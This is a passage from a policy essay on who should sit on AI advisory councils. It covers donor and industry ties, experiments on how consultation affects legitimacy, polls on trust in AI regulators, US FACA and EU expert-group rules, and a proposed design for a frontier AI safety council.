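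The figures were much higher on some panels. Consumer representatives had links to groups with drug-company funding at 89% of meetings on nervous system drugs. Representatives often didn't disclose their links to sponsor-funded groups at the meeting. The FDA's disclosure form covers such links under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2% of the form and is easy to overlook. The true figures are probably higher, because Kanter and Mankowitz assumed that a group had no drug-company donors if they couldn't find any.

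The study didn't test whether these links changed any votes. One vote seldom decides a panel's recommendation, but a representative may also hold back an objection that nobody else would think to raise. A government that relies on one person for the public's view loses a great deal if that person has a reason to keep quiet.

There seems to be no similar count for AI bodies, but the same kind of link exists. The head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, sat on the Homeland Security board, and a member of its European arm co-chairs the EU's Advisory Forum. The group accepts donations from technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, though this doesn't always stop it from criticising donors. In 2021 it organised a letter from more than 90 organisations against Apple's plan to scan users' photos for images of child abuse.

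Non-profits that work on catastrophic AI risk depend on a small number of donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave roughly $400 million to AI safety work in 2025, more than six times as much as the next largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype and also invested early in Anthropic, finances another fund that gave about $35 million. Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI, supports safety research through Schmidt Sciences.

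AI companies are also becoming donors. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits, and money from founders, employees and company budgets all comes from "the same handful of companies". The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, was expected to give around $250 million in 2026, but Manifund notes that non-profits can't apply to it for AI safety funding.

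A donor who owns Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer rules acceptable to Anthropic. This is probably a weaker influence than a drug company's money. Tallinn, for example, supports speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could cost Anthropic a great deal.

Donors' convictions may matter more than their shares. A donor who believes AI could end humanity will mostly fund research on that danger, and the recipients may know little about housing discrimination. In 2023 Open Philanthropy was helping pay for fellows working on AI in congressional offices, and critics complained that this drew attention away from existing harms. Other donors have different priorities. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years to work on AI and subjects such as democracy, education and jobs.

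A donor's convictions can narrow what an advisory body hears, even if the donor gains nothing when a government takes the advice. In that respect they differ from a drug company's fee, which creates a conflict of interest. Ayres and Braithwaite worried that a "fourth interest", such as a political party, might win over a group's leaders at the expense of its members, and a dominant donor could do the same. If one donor pays for most of the groups in a field, the rivals for a seat may all depend on that donor, which could weaken the competition that is supposed to keep each group honest.

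Two civil society seats are much better than one if their holders work on different harms and have different donors, but the second may add very little if both holders rely on the same donor.

### The companies that use AI

The third party can be a business rather than a non-profit. Ayres and Braithwaite suggested that an association of car rental firms might be a good watchdog for car quality, and that flour millers might be the best people to challenge an agreement that kept wheat prices high. By the same reasoning, a bank or an airline that depends on AI models has a commercial reason to monitor the developers that supply them.

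Some of these deployers now want a larger say. In August 2026, Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, was trying to unite large companies behind a common approach to AI risk (Almazora, 2026, *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking*). On 19 November, JPMorgan, General Motors, Pfizer, FedEx, GE Aerospace, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter, they said that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*). ExecutiveBiz describes a similar group, the AI Integrators Council, for companies that build AI into their own products.

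Deployers were not entirely "left out", since the head of Delta Air Lines sat on the Homeland Security board. But they have a complaint that a council of developers would have little reason to raise. John Bailey, an adviser to the Deployer Council, told Mills that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. A hospital or bank can't protect people from a fault it hasn't heard about, so on this question the deployers' interest is close to the public's. Deployers also know how models fail in ordinary use, which a developer may not see in its own tests.

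On other questions, deployers are likely to side with developers. Bailey worried about a "kill switch", because shutting down a model abruptly after an incident could endanger critical systems that companies have built around it. That risk is a good reason to require backup plans, but it also gives deployers a motive to oppose any strong power to withdraw a dangerous model. The Deployer Council also wants to promote the benefits of AI, and JPMorgan and Johnson & Johnson both favoured voluntary standards in their 2025 comments on the Action Plan.

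Deployers are also poor representatives of the people they use AI on. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses someone a loan, the bank and the developer may both prefer that nobody audits the system.

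## Does the membership affect whether people accept the result?

Unions, campaigners and deployers can tell officials things that developers leave out. Supporters of balanced membership also argue that people accept a rule more readily if they believe officials heard everyone it affects. Political scientists use the term "legitimacy" for the degree to which people accept a decision as rightly made, even if they dislike it. Legitimacy is different from quality, because the public could accept a balanced council's advice even if it recommended a useless safety test.

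### Who takes part, how it is run, and what it achieves

Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, distinguish three kinds of legitimacy, following the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part. Throughput legitimacy comes from how officials run the process, for example whether people with different views can argue with each other and whether outsiders can see how the decision was made. Output legitimacy comes from whether people think the policy solves the problem.

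A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the others. The EU's general-purpose AI code had high input legitimacy because many groups took part, but the providers' separate workshops weakened its throughput legitimacy. President Trump's testing order of June 2026 had very little of either, since executives made their objections by telephone, but it could still gain output legitimacy if the tests detect a dangerous model. The US Homeland Security board had a fairly broad membership but too little time to earn any output legitimacy.

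Adding members can increase input but make discussion harder. With 174 members, the EU's Advisory Forum is too large to have much of a discussion.

### Experiments on who gets a hearing

Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, surveyed 9,357 people in Britain, the United States and Germany. Each person read two short accounts of a parliament's decision, one on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and one on limits to the sugar in drinks. In some versions, parliament had invited equal numbers of business groups and citizen groups (environmental or consumer organisations) to a hearing. In others, it had invited more of one kind than the other, or neither. The researchers also randomly varied whether the measure passed, which groups got what they wanted, and what most of the public thought.

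People then rated how fair and democratic the process was and whether it had taken all relevant views into account. On a five-point scale, ratings were highest when parliament invited equal numbers from citizen groups and business. They were 0.33 points lower when citizen groups outnumbered business, 0.49 lower when business outnumbered citizen groups, and 0.95 lower when parliament invited neither.

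People seem to have minded business dominance more than citizen-group dominance because they saw business as richer and less representative. In Britain and the United States, the researchers also asked how wealthy each kind of group was and how well it represented society. People who saw no difference between business and citizen groups hardly cared which was in the majority. Those who thought business was far richer, or far less representative, rated a business-dominated hearing 0.8 to 1.0 points below one dominated by citizen groups. Frontier developers are among the richest companies in the world, so a council they dominate might lose more than the average of 0.49 points, although the experiment didn't include AI companies.

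Giving citizen groups the policy they wanted didn't make up for their small share of the seats. When the decision pleased only them, business dominance still lowered ratings by about 0.40 points, which was not reliably different from the 0.50-point drop when the decision pleased both sides. When the decision pleased only business, the drop was 0.63 points. This suggests that a government that takes advice from a panel dominated by executives would still get some blame for the panel's membership, even if it then passed a strict rule.

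Someone strongly in favour of the decision rated the process about 0.65 points higher than someone strongly against it, a bigger gap than business dominance produced. But Rasmussen and Reher measured opinions of the process, and people can go along with a decision they think was made unfairly or fight one they think was made fairly.

Beyers and Arras measured both. They showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders an invented newspaper article in which the European Environment Agency proposed organic packaging for all food, a rule that would be costly for companies and possibly for shoppers. The article's five versions differed in whom the agency had consulted. The table shows how acceptable people found the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

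| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups only | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who wanted to comment | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of both business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens saw a committee with only business members as no better than no consultation. The result for parliamentary hearings looks different, but the business-dominated hearings still included some citizen groups. If that explains the difference, one or two outside members could add a fair amount to an AI council's legitimacy. This is a little worrying, because they may change the advice very little.

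Company leaders also gave the mixed committee the highest score. There were few of them, so its lead over the business-only committee could be due to chance, but they showed no sign of preferring the business-only one.

### Does a fair process make people accept a rule they dislike?

For both citizens and company leaders, the version of the article they read made no reliable difference to whether they accepted the packaging rule itself. This is a serious problem for the claim that balanced membership wins acceptance for a policy.

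More encouragingly, Beyers and Arras found that opinions of the procedure were most closely tied to acceptance among the people most likely to dislike the rule. Right-leaning citizens generally liked the rule less. Among the most right-wing, predicted acceptance was 0.36 for those who thought poorly of the procedure and 0.80 for those who thought well of it. Among the most left-wing, the figures were 0.72 and 0.91.

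However, the researchers randomly assigned only the committees, so some people may have rated the procedure favorably because they already liked the rule. Beyers and Arras warn against treating the link between opinions of the procedure and acceptance of the rule as cause and effect, and their figures support the warning. Citizens rated the mixed committee's procedure about 0.17 higher than no consultation. If a better opinion of the procedure caused acceptance as strongly as the two were correlated, acceptance should have risen by about 0.09. It did not rise, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. The average could still hide an effect among opponents.

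Older experiments found the effect that the Belgian one didn't. Rasmussen and Reher describe laboratory studies by Terwel and colleagues (2010), in which students considered a fictional advisory body on capturing and storing carbon dioxide. Students accepted the decision more readily when industry and environmental groups had an equal voice than when one side had more, and which side had more made no significant difference. These studies are the closest match to an AI council, but a student sample is weak evidence about the public. The Belgian result also has weaknesses, since the citizens belonged to a self-selected panel, most of them already liked the packaging rule, and Belgians are used to negotiated policy.

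There is good evidence that a one-sided membership makes a process look worse, but the evidence that it makes people reject the policy is mixed.

### Whom do people trust to set the rules for AI?

Scientists and independent experts usually rank highest in polls that include them as an option. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 US adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked in the top three, and technology companies ranked fourth. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, but other polls have produced similar results. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government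 and the AI industry to regulate AI.

British opinion seems similar. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports an Ada Lovelace Institute survey of 1,928 adults. In it, 89% thought it important to regulate AI independently, and 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

Support for the companies varies a great deal with the question asked. The table below draws on two Fox News polls of registered voters (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*; Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*), a Gallup survey (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*), and a poll of 1,690 adults (Verasight, 2026, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?*).

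| Question | Companies | Government | Others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who should oversee AI? One answer only (Balara, December 2025) | 28% | States 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | Not offered |
| Who should have a great deal of responsibility? Each rated separately (Balara, May 2026) | 54% | Federal 51%, states 39% | Not reported |
| Who should make the rules? (Vigers and Lall, September 2025) | Together 53%, each for itself 16% | 54% | Not reported |
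| Who should test AI for safety before release? (Vigers and Lall, September 2025) | Each company 37% | 48% | Independent experts 72% |
| Who should have the final say in a safety dispute? (Verasight, June 2026) | 15% | 49% | Not reported |

In the first row, 61% of voters chose some part of government, but because the pollsters split government into three options, the result could be reported as showing that voters trust the technology industry most. In the second row, "responsibility" is ambiguous, because someone may think companies have a duty to make safe products without wanting them to write the law. Companies do much worse when the question is who should check their products or overrule the other side.

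Naming a company changes how people answer. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of AI models, while the two were in a public dispute. Of those asked, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, so more than half chose neither. In the same poll, only 9% thought that AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. People would probably be just as suspicious of a developer-dominated council, even if its advice were strict.

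Despite these answers, Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Distrust was lower on a differently worded question in Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, where 47% had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively and 44% had at least some.

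Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 Americans whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. Many people seem to want several parties involved, which fits the preference for mixed committees in Belgium. However, none of these questions was about an advisory council.

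### Does low legitimacy cost anything?

Sargent and colleagues warn that people may resist oversight by institutions they distrust, even if the oversight is technically sound. That is plausible, but their survey didn't test it. The evidence that such distrust causes practical problems comes mostly from single cases.

Some groups do boycott advisory bodies. Health groups left England's Responsibility Deal, and critics of Canada's AI task force organised their own consultation. A body that loses such groups also loses their expertise. But these organisations had a professional interest in the subject, so their protests are weak evidence of how the wider public reacts.

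A one-sided advisory body risks a lawsuit where the law requires balanced membership. In October 2020 a US federal judge ruled that a Justice Department commission on policing had broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The commission's members all came from law enforcement, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, had sued. The commission still published its report, with a notice about the violation. The ruling was based on the statute and did not depend on whether the public knew about the commission.

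It is much harder to show that an unbalanced membership makes the next government reverse a policy. The Homeland Security board's membership neither caused nor prevented its end, since the department's other committees ended too. Trust in AI regulation also seems to depend on who is in power. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. One conjecture is that a balanced council might make a policy last longer by giving both parties' supporters a stake in it.

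A frontier safety rule binds a handful of companies and requires almost nothing of the public, so the legitimacy that matters for compliance is mostly legitimacy in developers' eyes. Company leaders in Belgium rated a committee made up only of citizen groups not significantly better than no consultation, so a council that excluded developers might give them a grievance. But including them doesn't guarantee cooperation, as Meta's refusal to sign the EU's code shows.

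### What if nobody notices?

Most people never hear of advisory bodies, and sceptics of the idea that membership matters think the public judges policy by its results. Researchers tell the subjects of an experiment exactly who sat on the body, which few news reports do. Beyers and Arras cite a study of survey data from 26 countries in which the United Nations' legitimacy depended largely on confidence in what it achieved, not on whom it consulted. Americans don't seem to feel strongly about participation in AI policy either. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, 43% called community input in AI decisions "very important".

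This objection is strong against claims about the general public but weaker against claims about people who follow policy closely. Rasmussen and Reher (2024) report in *Public opinion towards Interest groups* that citizens with ties to cause groups were more sensitive to how well those groups were represented. These citizens are also the most likely to campaign or complain. Journalists sometimes take up the subject too. Rasmussen and Reher mention a *Washington Post* column that attacked a Senate hearing on college athletes' commercial rights for leaving out the athletes.

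Judging safety rules by their results also works badly for rare disasters, because years can pass without one even if the rules are useless. People may instead judge the rules by who wrote them and whether those people seemed trustworthy. If a serious accident did happen, reporters and opposition politicians would probably look up who had advised the government, and a membership that had gone unnoticed until then could discredit sound rules. None of the experiments tested this.

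## Which rules keep interested advice useful?

A government that wants its AI advice to withstand scrutiny can start with existing rules. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) governs how agencies appoint and run advisory committees, and the European Commission has its own rules for expert groups. Both sets of rules do more to show the public who sat on a body than to control how it produced its advice.

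### What FACA requires

An agency that sets up a committee under FACA must write a charter stating the committee's task, and choose members who suit that task and together represent a balance of viewpoints. It must announce meetings in advance, hold them in public unless an exemption applies, keep detailed minutes and let the public read the committee's papers. It must also guard against inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members. When a presidential committee publishes a report, the president has a year to tell Congress what the government will do about it, or why it will do nothing.

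Five years after the Act passed, Gage (1977) found in *The Federal Advisory Committee System* that Congress had never defined balance, so an agency could divide the seats evenly between interests or appoint one dissenter to a committee of people who agreed. Most agencies looked at members' sex, race and home region and paid little attention to who employed or funded them. The National Petroleum Council, which advised the Interior Department on energy, represented most of the major oil companies and, under pressure, added only a few consumer and environmental members. Senator Lee Metcalf sued over its membership but lacked legal standing.

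Judges have since let people sue if a committee's work directly affects them. In 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of a federal vaccine committee and appointed new ones, and medical groups sued the government. The federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, checked the new members' experience against the committee's charter, which calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation. He found that only six of the 15 seemed to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. Murphy concluded that the medical groups would probably win, and blocked 13 appointees from serving.

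This test would identify only some unbalanced AI councils. If a council were chartered to advise on catastrophic risk from frontier models, a judge could ask how many members had worked on that risk. But a council of developers' executives might pass because they know the technology, even if they all opposed binding rules. Courts are more cautious about judging whether members' viewpoints are balanced. Murphy quoted an appeals court's remark that an agency can balance a committee in many ways, and when a charter is as broad as "science and technology", a judge has little to measure members against.

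A successful lawsuit also doesn't produce good advice. The vaccine committee has not met since the ruling, and had cancelled two meetings by the time of the appeal hearing in October 2026. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports the government's complaint that the committee lacked enough members to issue recommendations on flu shots. The appeal judges also questioned the order, and one said it didn't explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees. The 2020 ruling against the policing commission, by contrast, didn't stop its report.

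FACA may also stop applying when a body becomes more powerful. In a scheduling order in the vaccine case, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*, Murphy (2026) asked both sides whether the Act covered the committee. The Supreme Court had written in 2025 that a similar health task force "ceased to be an advisory committee" once Congress made its recommendations binding. Both sides agreed that the Act covered the vaccine committee. But Congress might unintentionally release an AI council from the rules on balance and openness if it gave the council's testing standards legal force without writing those rules into the new law.

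### What escapes the Act

The simplest way around FACA is to do the work in a smaller group. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency exempted some study panels from the Act because they reported to an advisory committee and not to the agency. The panels kept no minutes, although the committee relied on their assessments. Regulations still let a subcommittee meet in private if the full committee deliberates on the subcommittee's work before adopting it. An engineer at an AI developer could therefore draft an advisory council's recommendations in a private subgroup, and the public would see only the final discussion.

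Agencies can also avoid calling a group a committee. Gage describes a group made up entirely of oil companies, shipping companies and federal officials, which advised the Coast Guard against requiring double bottoms on large oil tankers. The Coast Guard used most of the advice in a proposed rule while claiming that the Act didn't apply. In 2025, the FDA held five "expert panels", and its officials told GAO that these were not advisory committees under the Act.

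FACA doesn't cover bodies made up only of federal officials, or meetings where officials ask people for their individual opinions. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force can therefore talk to one developer after another without opening the meetings to the public. The National Security Commission on AI had outside members, but it met in private for more than a year until a privacy group sued and a judge ruled in 2020 that FACA applied.

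Formal committees can also close their meetings. Karty (2002), in *Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees*, compared closed meetings with interest-group membership and with who had created each committee. Closed meetings were most common in committees that Congress and an agency had created jointly, especially some in the agriculture and commerce departments. These are correlations from an unusual six-year period in which the number of closed meetings tripled, and Karty warned that they might not hold at other times. They also have an innocent explanation, since a committee that handles trade secrets needs both company members and closed meetings. The study is a reason to ask why a meeting is closed, but not to assume that anything improper happened there.

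### How the European rules compare

The European Commission's 2016 decision on expert groups is stricter than FACA in some ways and looser in others.

| | US committees under FACA | European Commission expert groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | A legal duty that people directly affected can enforce in court | A duty to seek balance as far as possible; complaints usually go to the European Ombudsman, who can't overrule the Commission |
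| Meetings | Public unless an exemption applies | Normally private |
| Records | Minutes and working papers open to the public | Agendas and minutes in an online register, with exceptions |
| Dissent | No right to publish one | If the group votes, members who lose or abstain can attach their reasons |
| Lobbying | No general duty for members to register | Organisations and people who represent interests must be in the EU's lobby register |

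The best European rule for AI advisory bodies is the right to attach a dissent, and the best American one is the requirement to meet in public. Neither set of rules covers informal contact. The European rules apply only to groups that the Commission formally creates, so they didn't stop the Commission from holding separate workshops for providers on the EU's AI code.

### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure lets officials discount what an adviser says, and it costs little. But it relies on advisers to declare their interests accurately. FDA officials told GAO that they don't check advisory committee members' declarations against other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. When the agency grants a waiver to let a member with a financial conflict take part, it publishes the waiver and the size of the interest at least 15 days beforehand. It doesn't publish the separate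 permissions it gives to members who might only appear biased. In 2019 it withdrew its guidance on how it decides what counts as a conflict. It still hadn't issued a replacement when GAO reported in March 2026, more than 13 years after Congress told it to issue new guidance.

Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers looked closely at a jar of coins and helped other people guess its value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The experiment was very different from a council meeting, but it is a good reason not to assume that declaring interests fixes biased advice.

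Recusal, which keeps a member out of a particular discussion, is stronger. It has excluded few of the FDA's opioid experts. GAO examined 17 meetings that the committees reviewing these drugs held between 2018 and 2025, and found that 15 of 496 invitations ended in a recusal. The FDA granted one waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing companies, and seven times it allowed members who might appear biased to take part.

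The committee on cancer drugs had more trouble with conflicts of interest. Over almost the same period, its members were invited 673 times and stepped aside 57 times, and the FDA granted 24 waivers. AI is probably closer to cancer drugs than to opioids, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

Recusal suits an academic who consults for only one company, because the academic can sit out discussions of that company's model and join the rest. On drug panels, this kind of exclusive tie was associated with favourable votes. Recusal makes no sense for a developer's chief executive, who would have to leave for almost every question about frontier safety.

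The FDA has a better arrangement for such people. A company employee can represent the industry on a drug panel without a vote and without conflict checks, but by law is supposed to come from a company that the panel's decision won't directly affect. In April 2025 the agency said it would remove these members wherever the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of industry influence. Members without a vote can still persuade others, so removing them may reduce influence a little, but the panels also lose someone who can explain how a factory works. The condition about unaffected companies would be hard to apply to an AI council, since a testing rule would affect every frontier developer.

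### Limits on who may sit

A cap on industry seats prevents companies from outvoting everyone else and makes it harder to present an industry position as the finding of a mixed group. No study has tested how a cap affects the quality of AI advice, and the nearest evidence is mixed. A 2007 law limited how many waivers the FDA could grant to advisory panel members with financial conflicts. Waivers became rarer, but Cooper and Golec found that the panels also lost expertise. Congress removed the limit in 2012.

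A ban on one type of member is easy to get around. In October 2011 the Obama administration told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees. Straus, Ginsberg and colleagues (2015) followed lobbyists on committees from 2009 to 2012 in *Restricting Membership* and found that fewer served after the ban, though some stayed. A company could instead send an executive who wasn't a registered lobbyist. Some lobbyists sued, and in 2014 the government narrowed the ban to exempt people who openly represented an interest. That was a sensible correction, because a lobbyist may mislead people by sitting as an independent expert but not by openly speaking for a company.

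Officials can also use a conflict rule to tilt a committee. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists from its advisory committees if they held EPA research grants, but not if they had industry funding. The EPA justified the rule as a way to protect independence, but it removed academics, and a court struck it down in 2020. An AI council could face the same problem if it excluded everyone with a grant from an AI safety donor but accepted people who owned shares in a cloud company.

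A cap for an AI council should therefore limit votes more tightly than voices, and leave room for companies that disagree with each other.

Money can bring in people whom a cap alone would not. A developer pays its own staff to prepare for meetings, while a small charity may have to choose between serving on a council and doing its other work. The FDA generally pays members who serve as temporary government employees and covers their travel. The European Commission normally covers travel but not members' time. Paying for an analyst would help a critic more than covering travel would, because the critic's main weakness on frontier AI is a lack of information. It might also make groups less dependent on industry donors. Kanter and Mankowitz found such dependence to be common among groups linked to drug panels. But a group could become dependent on the government instead.

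Agencies can find more candidates at almost no cost. When a federal radiation office advertised vacancies on three committees in the 1970s, it received 39, 14 and 55 nominations, which Gage considered a manageable number. But finding people isn't enough if they get a lesser role. The Department of Agriculture dropped a plan to put consumer representatives on its technical committees and instead proposed a separate consumer committee whose members would have only a limited part in the expert panels.

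### Who writes the advice

If an independent chair and staff write the first draft, industry members lose the advantage of writing it. The EU's code is the most encouraging case, because independent experts drafted it and its duties on catastrophic risk survived. In England's Responsibility Deal, someone from industry chaired the alcohol network, and its pledges were weak. The two cases differ in too many other ways to show that the chair was the reason. Independence also depends on who makes the appointment, since a minister can choose a chair whose views are already known. The direct cost is salaries, which are trivial compared with the harm from a bad rule for frontier AI.

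Signed dissents would have shown which members of the Homeland Security board wanted a stricter framework. Germany's coal commission recorded environmental groups' objections and still reached a deal. But a member who can publish a dissent has less reason to compromise, and a company can quote its dissent when it later lobbies against the resulting rule. Members may also not use the right to dissent. Academics on Norwegian commissions, for example, seldom dissented.

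A council can also publish its technical findings before it discusses what to do. Developers' engineers could then help check the facts without taking part in the recommendations, and readers could accept one document and reject the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents findings without recommending policy, so the format can work, but nobody has compared it with a report that combines findings and recommendations.

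Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. For example, under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill to regulate the largest developers, a developer has done enough about catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Experts can estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths a faster economy is worth. A technical panel that decided whether the benefits outweigh the risk would present a political choice as part of a technical finding. Calling advice factual can also help an agency justify secrecy. The EPA used that argument, among others, to defend the secrecy of its study panels.

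### A duty to reply

A government can gain publicity by setting up a council and then ignore its report. FACA's one-year deadline for responding to presidential committees is a weak guard against this, since a frontier model can be obsolete within a year. A 2014 aviation security law is much better because it gives the Transportation Security Administration 90 days to answer each recommendation from its advisory committee, with a plan for those it accepts and a reason for each one it rejects.

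The agency's high acceptance rate in 2015 may mean that the duty worked, or that the committee avoided proposals the agency would have to reject in public. Officials can also satisfy the duty with empty phrases. Still, a legislator or journalist can check a written reason, and producing one takes a few days of an official's time. A written reason would be particularly valuable if the council asked for a strict test and the government chose a weaker one after hearing from developers privately.

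### The case against strict rules

Strict rules can exclude the people who know most, and this loss could be worse in frontier AI than on drug panels. That is a strong reason to include developers in a council's discussions, but a weaker reason to give them votes.

Delay is a more serious problem in AI than in most fields. Public notices, conflict checks and balanced appointments take months, and a lawsuit can take longer. The vaccine committee's cancelled meetings show that enforcing balance can leave the government without any advice. Some of these problems are avoidable. A standing council can check its members once and then meet at short notice, and a court could let a badly balanced body keep meeting while the government appointed the members needed to balance it.

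The hardest objection to answer is that rules push influence into private meetings. In October 1975 the EPA met with state officials about drinking water and invited members of an advisory committee, but denied that it was a committee meeting. It met environmentalists separately that month and told them it would greatly weaken the drinking water rules. The interested groups never all met together, and the environmentalists sued. The telephone calls before President Trump cancelled the signing of his AI testing order in May 2026 are a more recent example of private influence, although no council rule caused them.

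Each new rule for an open council makes a private call to officials more attractive to companies, but companies would make such calls even if there were no council. The better answer is to extend a light version of the rules to the calls. Officials could publish a list of the developers they spoke to about a pending recommendation, with the date and subject, and tell the council about any new technical claim. This would miss some conversations, and presidents might refuse to follow it, but it would make it harder for a company to tell a council one thing and a minister another.

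### What the 2026 AI bills would do

The July text of the FRONTIER Act is much more detailed about who may evaluate a developer than about who may advise the government. It would create an under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, who would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers. These organisations would have to disclose their funding, audit the ties of their own staff and leaders, and show that they were independent of the AI industry. They would lose their licences if a change compromised that independence. Large developers would also need yearly audits. The developer could pay for the audit, but the auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other.

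The bill would also create expert panels on specific catastrophic risks to advise the under secretary on granting and revoking licences. The clause that creates them sets no rule for who may sit on them and leaves their formation to later regulations. Developers would gain if a panel recommended against licensing a strict evaluator, so a panel with several of their employees could undo some of the independence the bill requires of evaluators. FACA would probably apply to the panels, but its vague requirement that membership be balanced is a poor substitute for the conflict-of-interest rules the bill sets for evaluators.

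Two other proposals would let officials learn more about AI models without a council's help. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would report to the state, unlike the embedded evaluators whom developers now admit by agreement. An advisory council could then spend less time working out what models can do and more time on what the government should require.

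### A council for frontier AI safety

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission of public and private members, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. That commission had five members from each party, its own staff and the power to issue subpoenas. A temporary commission suits Baird's question of what role the government should have in AI, but testing rules need a standing council because they must be revised regularly.

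Suppose such a council advised a regulator on how to test frontier models and when to delay a release. It could have 11 voting members:

- five specialists in model testing, computer security, biological risk, law and economics;
- two people from organisations that use AI in critical services, such as a hospital and a power company;
- two people from civil society groups that work on different harms and have different donors;
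- one person from a broad union federation;
- one former engineer from a frontier developer who no longer owns its shares.

Three developers with opposing interests would attend without a vote. For example, one might publish its models' weights while another sells access only through its own service. The table separates the features with some evidence behind them from those based mostly on judgement.

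| Feature | Basis | What supports it, and what is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No vote for anyone with a current financial tie to a single developer | Evidence | Such ties went with favourable votes on drug panels, though companies may choose advisers who already agree with them |
| Both political parties share the appointments | Part evidence | US presidents appoint people who think like them; nobody has shown that sharing the choice improves AI advice |
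| Voting members from several outside groups | Part evidence | Experiments show that people find mixed bodies fairer; the effect on quality is uncertain |
| Non-voting seats for developers that disagree | Theory and judgement | Models of advice favour opposing interests; developers might share less without a vote |
| Confidential access to test results for voting members | Theory and judgement | A critic who doesn't know the danger is a weak check; leaks are a risk |
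| Independent chair and staff, who write every draft | Judgement | A few cases point this way, without a fair comparison |
| Pay for members and an analyst for the smaller groups | Judgement | Some groups linked to drug panels took company money; no trial has tested public pay as a remedy |
| Findings first, then recommendations with signed dissents | Judgement | Existing bodies use both practices; their effect on quality is unknown |
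| Closed sessions only for secrets, and a public list of officials' contacts with developers | Judgement | Karty found only correlations between closed meetings and interest-group membership |
| A written reply to each recommendation within 90 days | Judgement | The aviation law shows that an agency can do it |

The five specialists have much the same role as the independent members of the Dutch Social and Economic Council, but they would also need the developers' test results. The regulator would therefore need its own legal right to the results and permission to share them with the council. Congress could instead give the council subpoena power, as it did for the 2001 commission, but developers would probably fight each subpoena, and a regulator with regular access would get the results faster.

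Developers might refuse to attend a council on which they couldn't vote. They would still have reasons to attend, since the council would publish its findings without them and a rival might be there. If they stayed away, the biggest gap in the council's information would be the cost and feasibility of safeguards. The council could offer them a hearing on each draft rule before the vote. It could also publish any cost estimate they gave, so that the regulator could compare it with the actual cost a year later.
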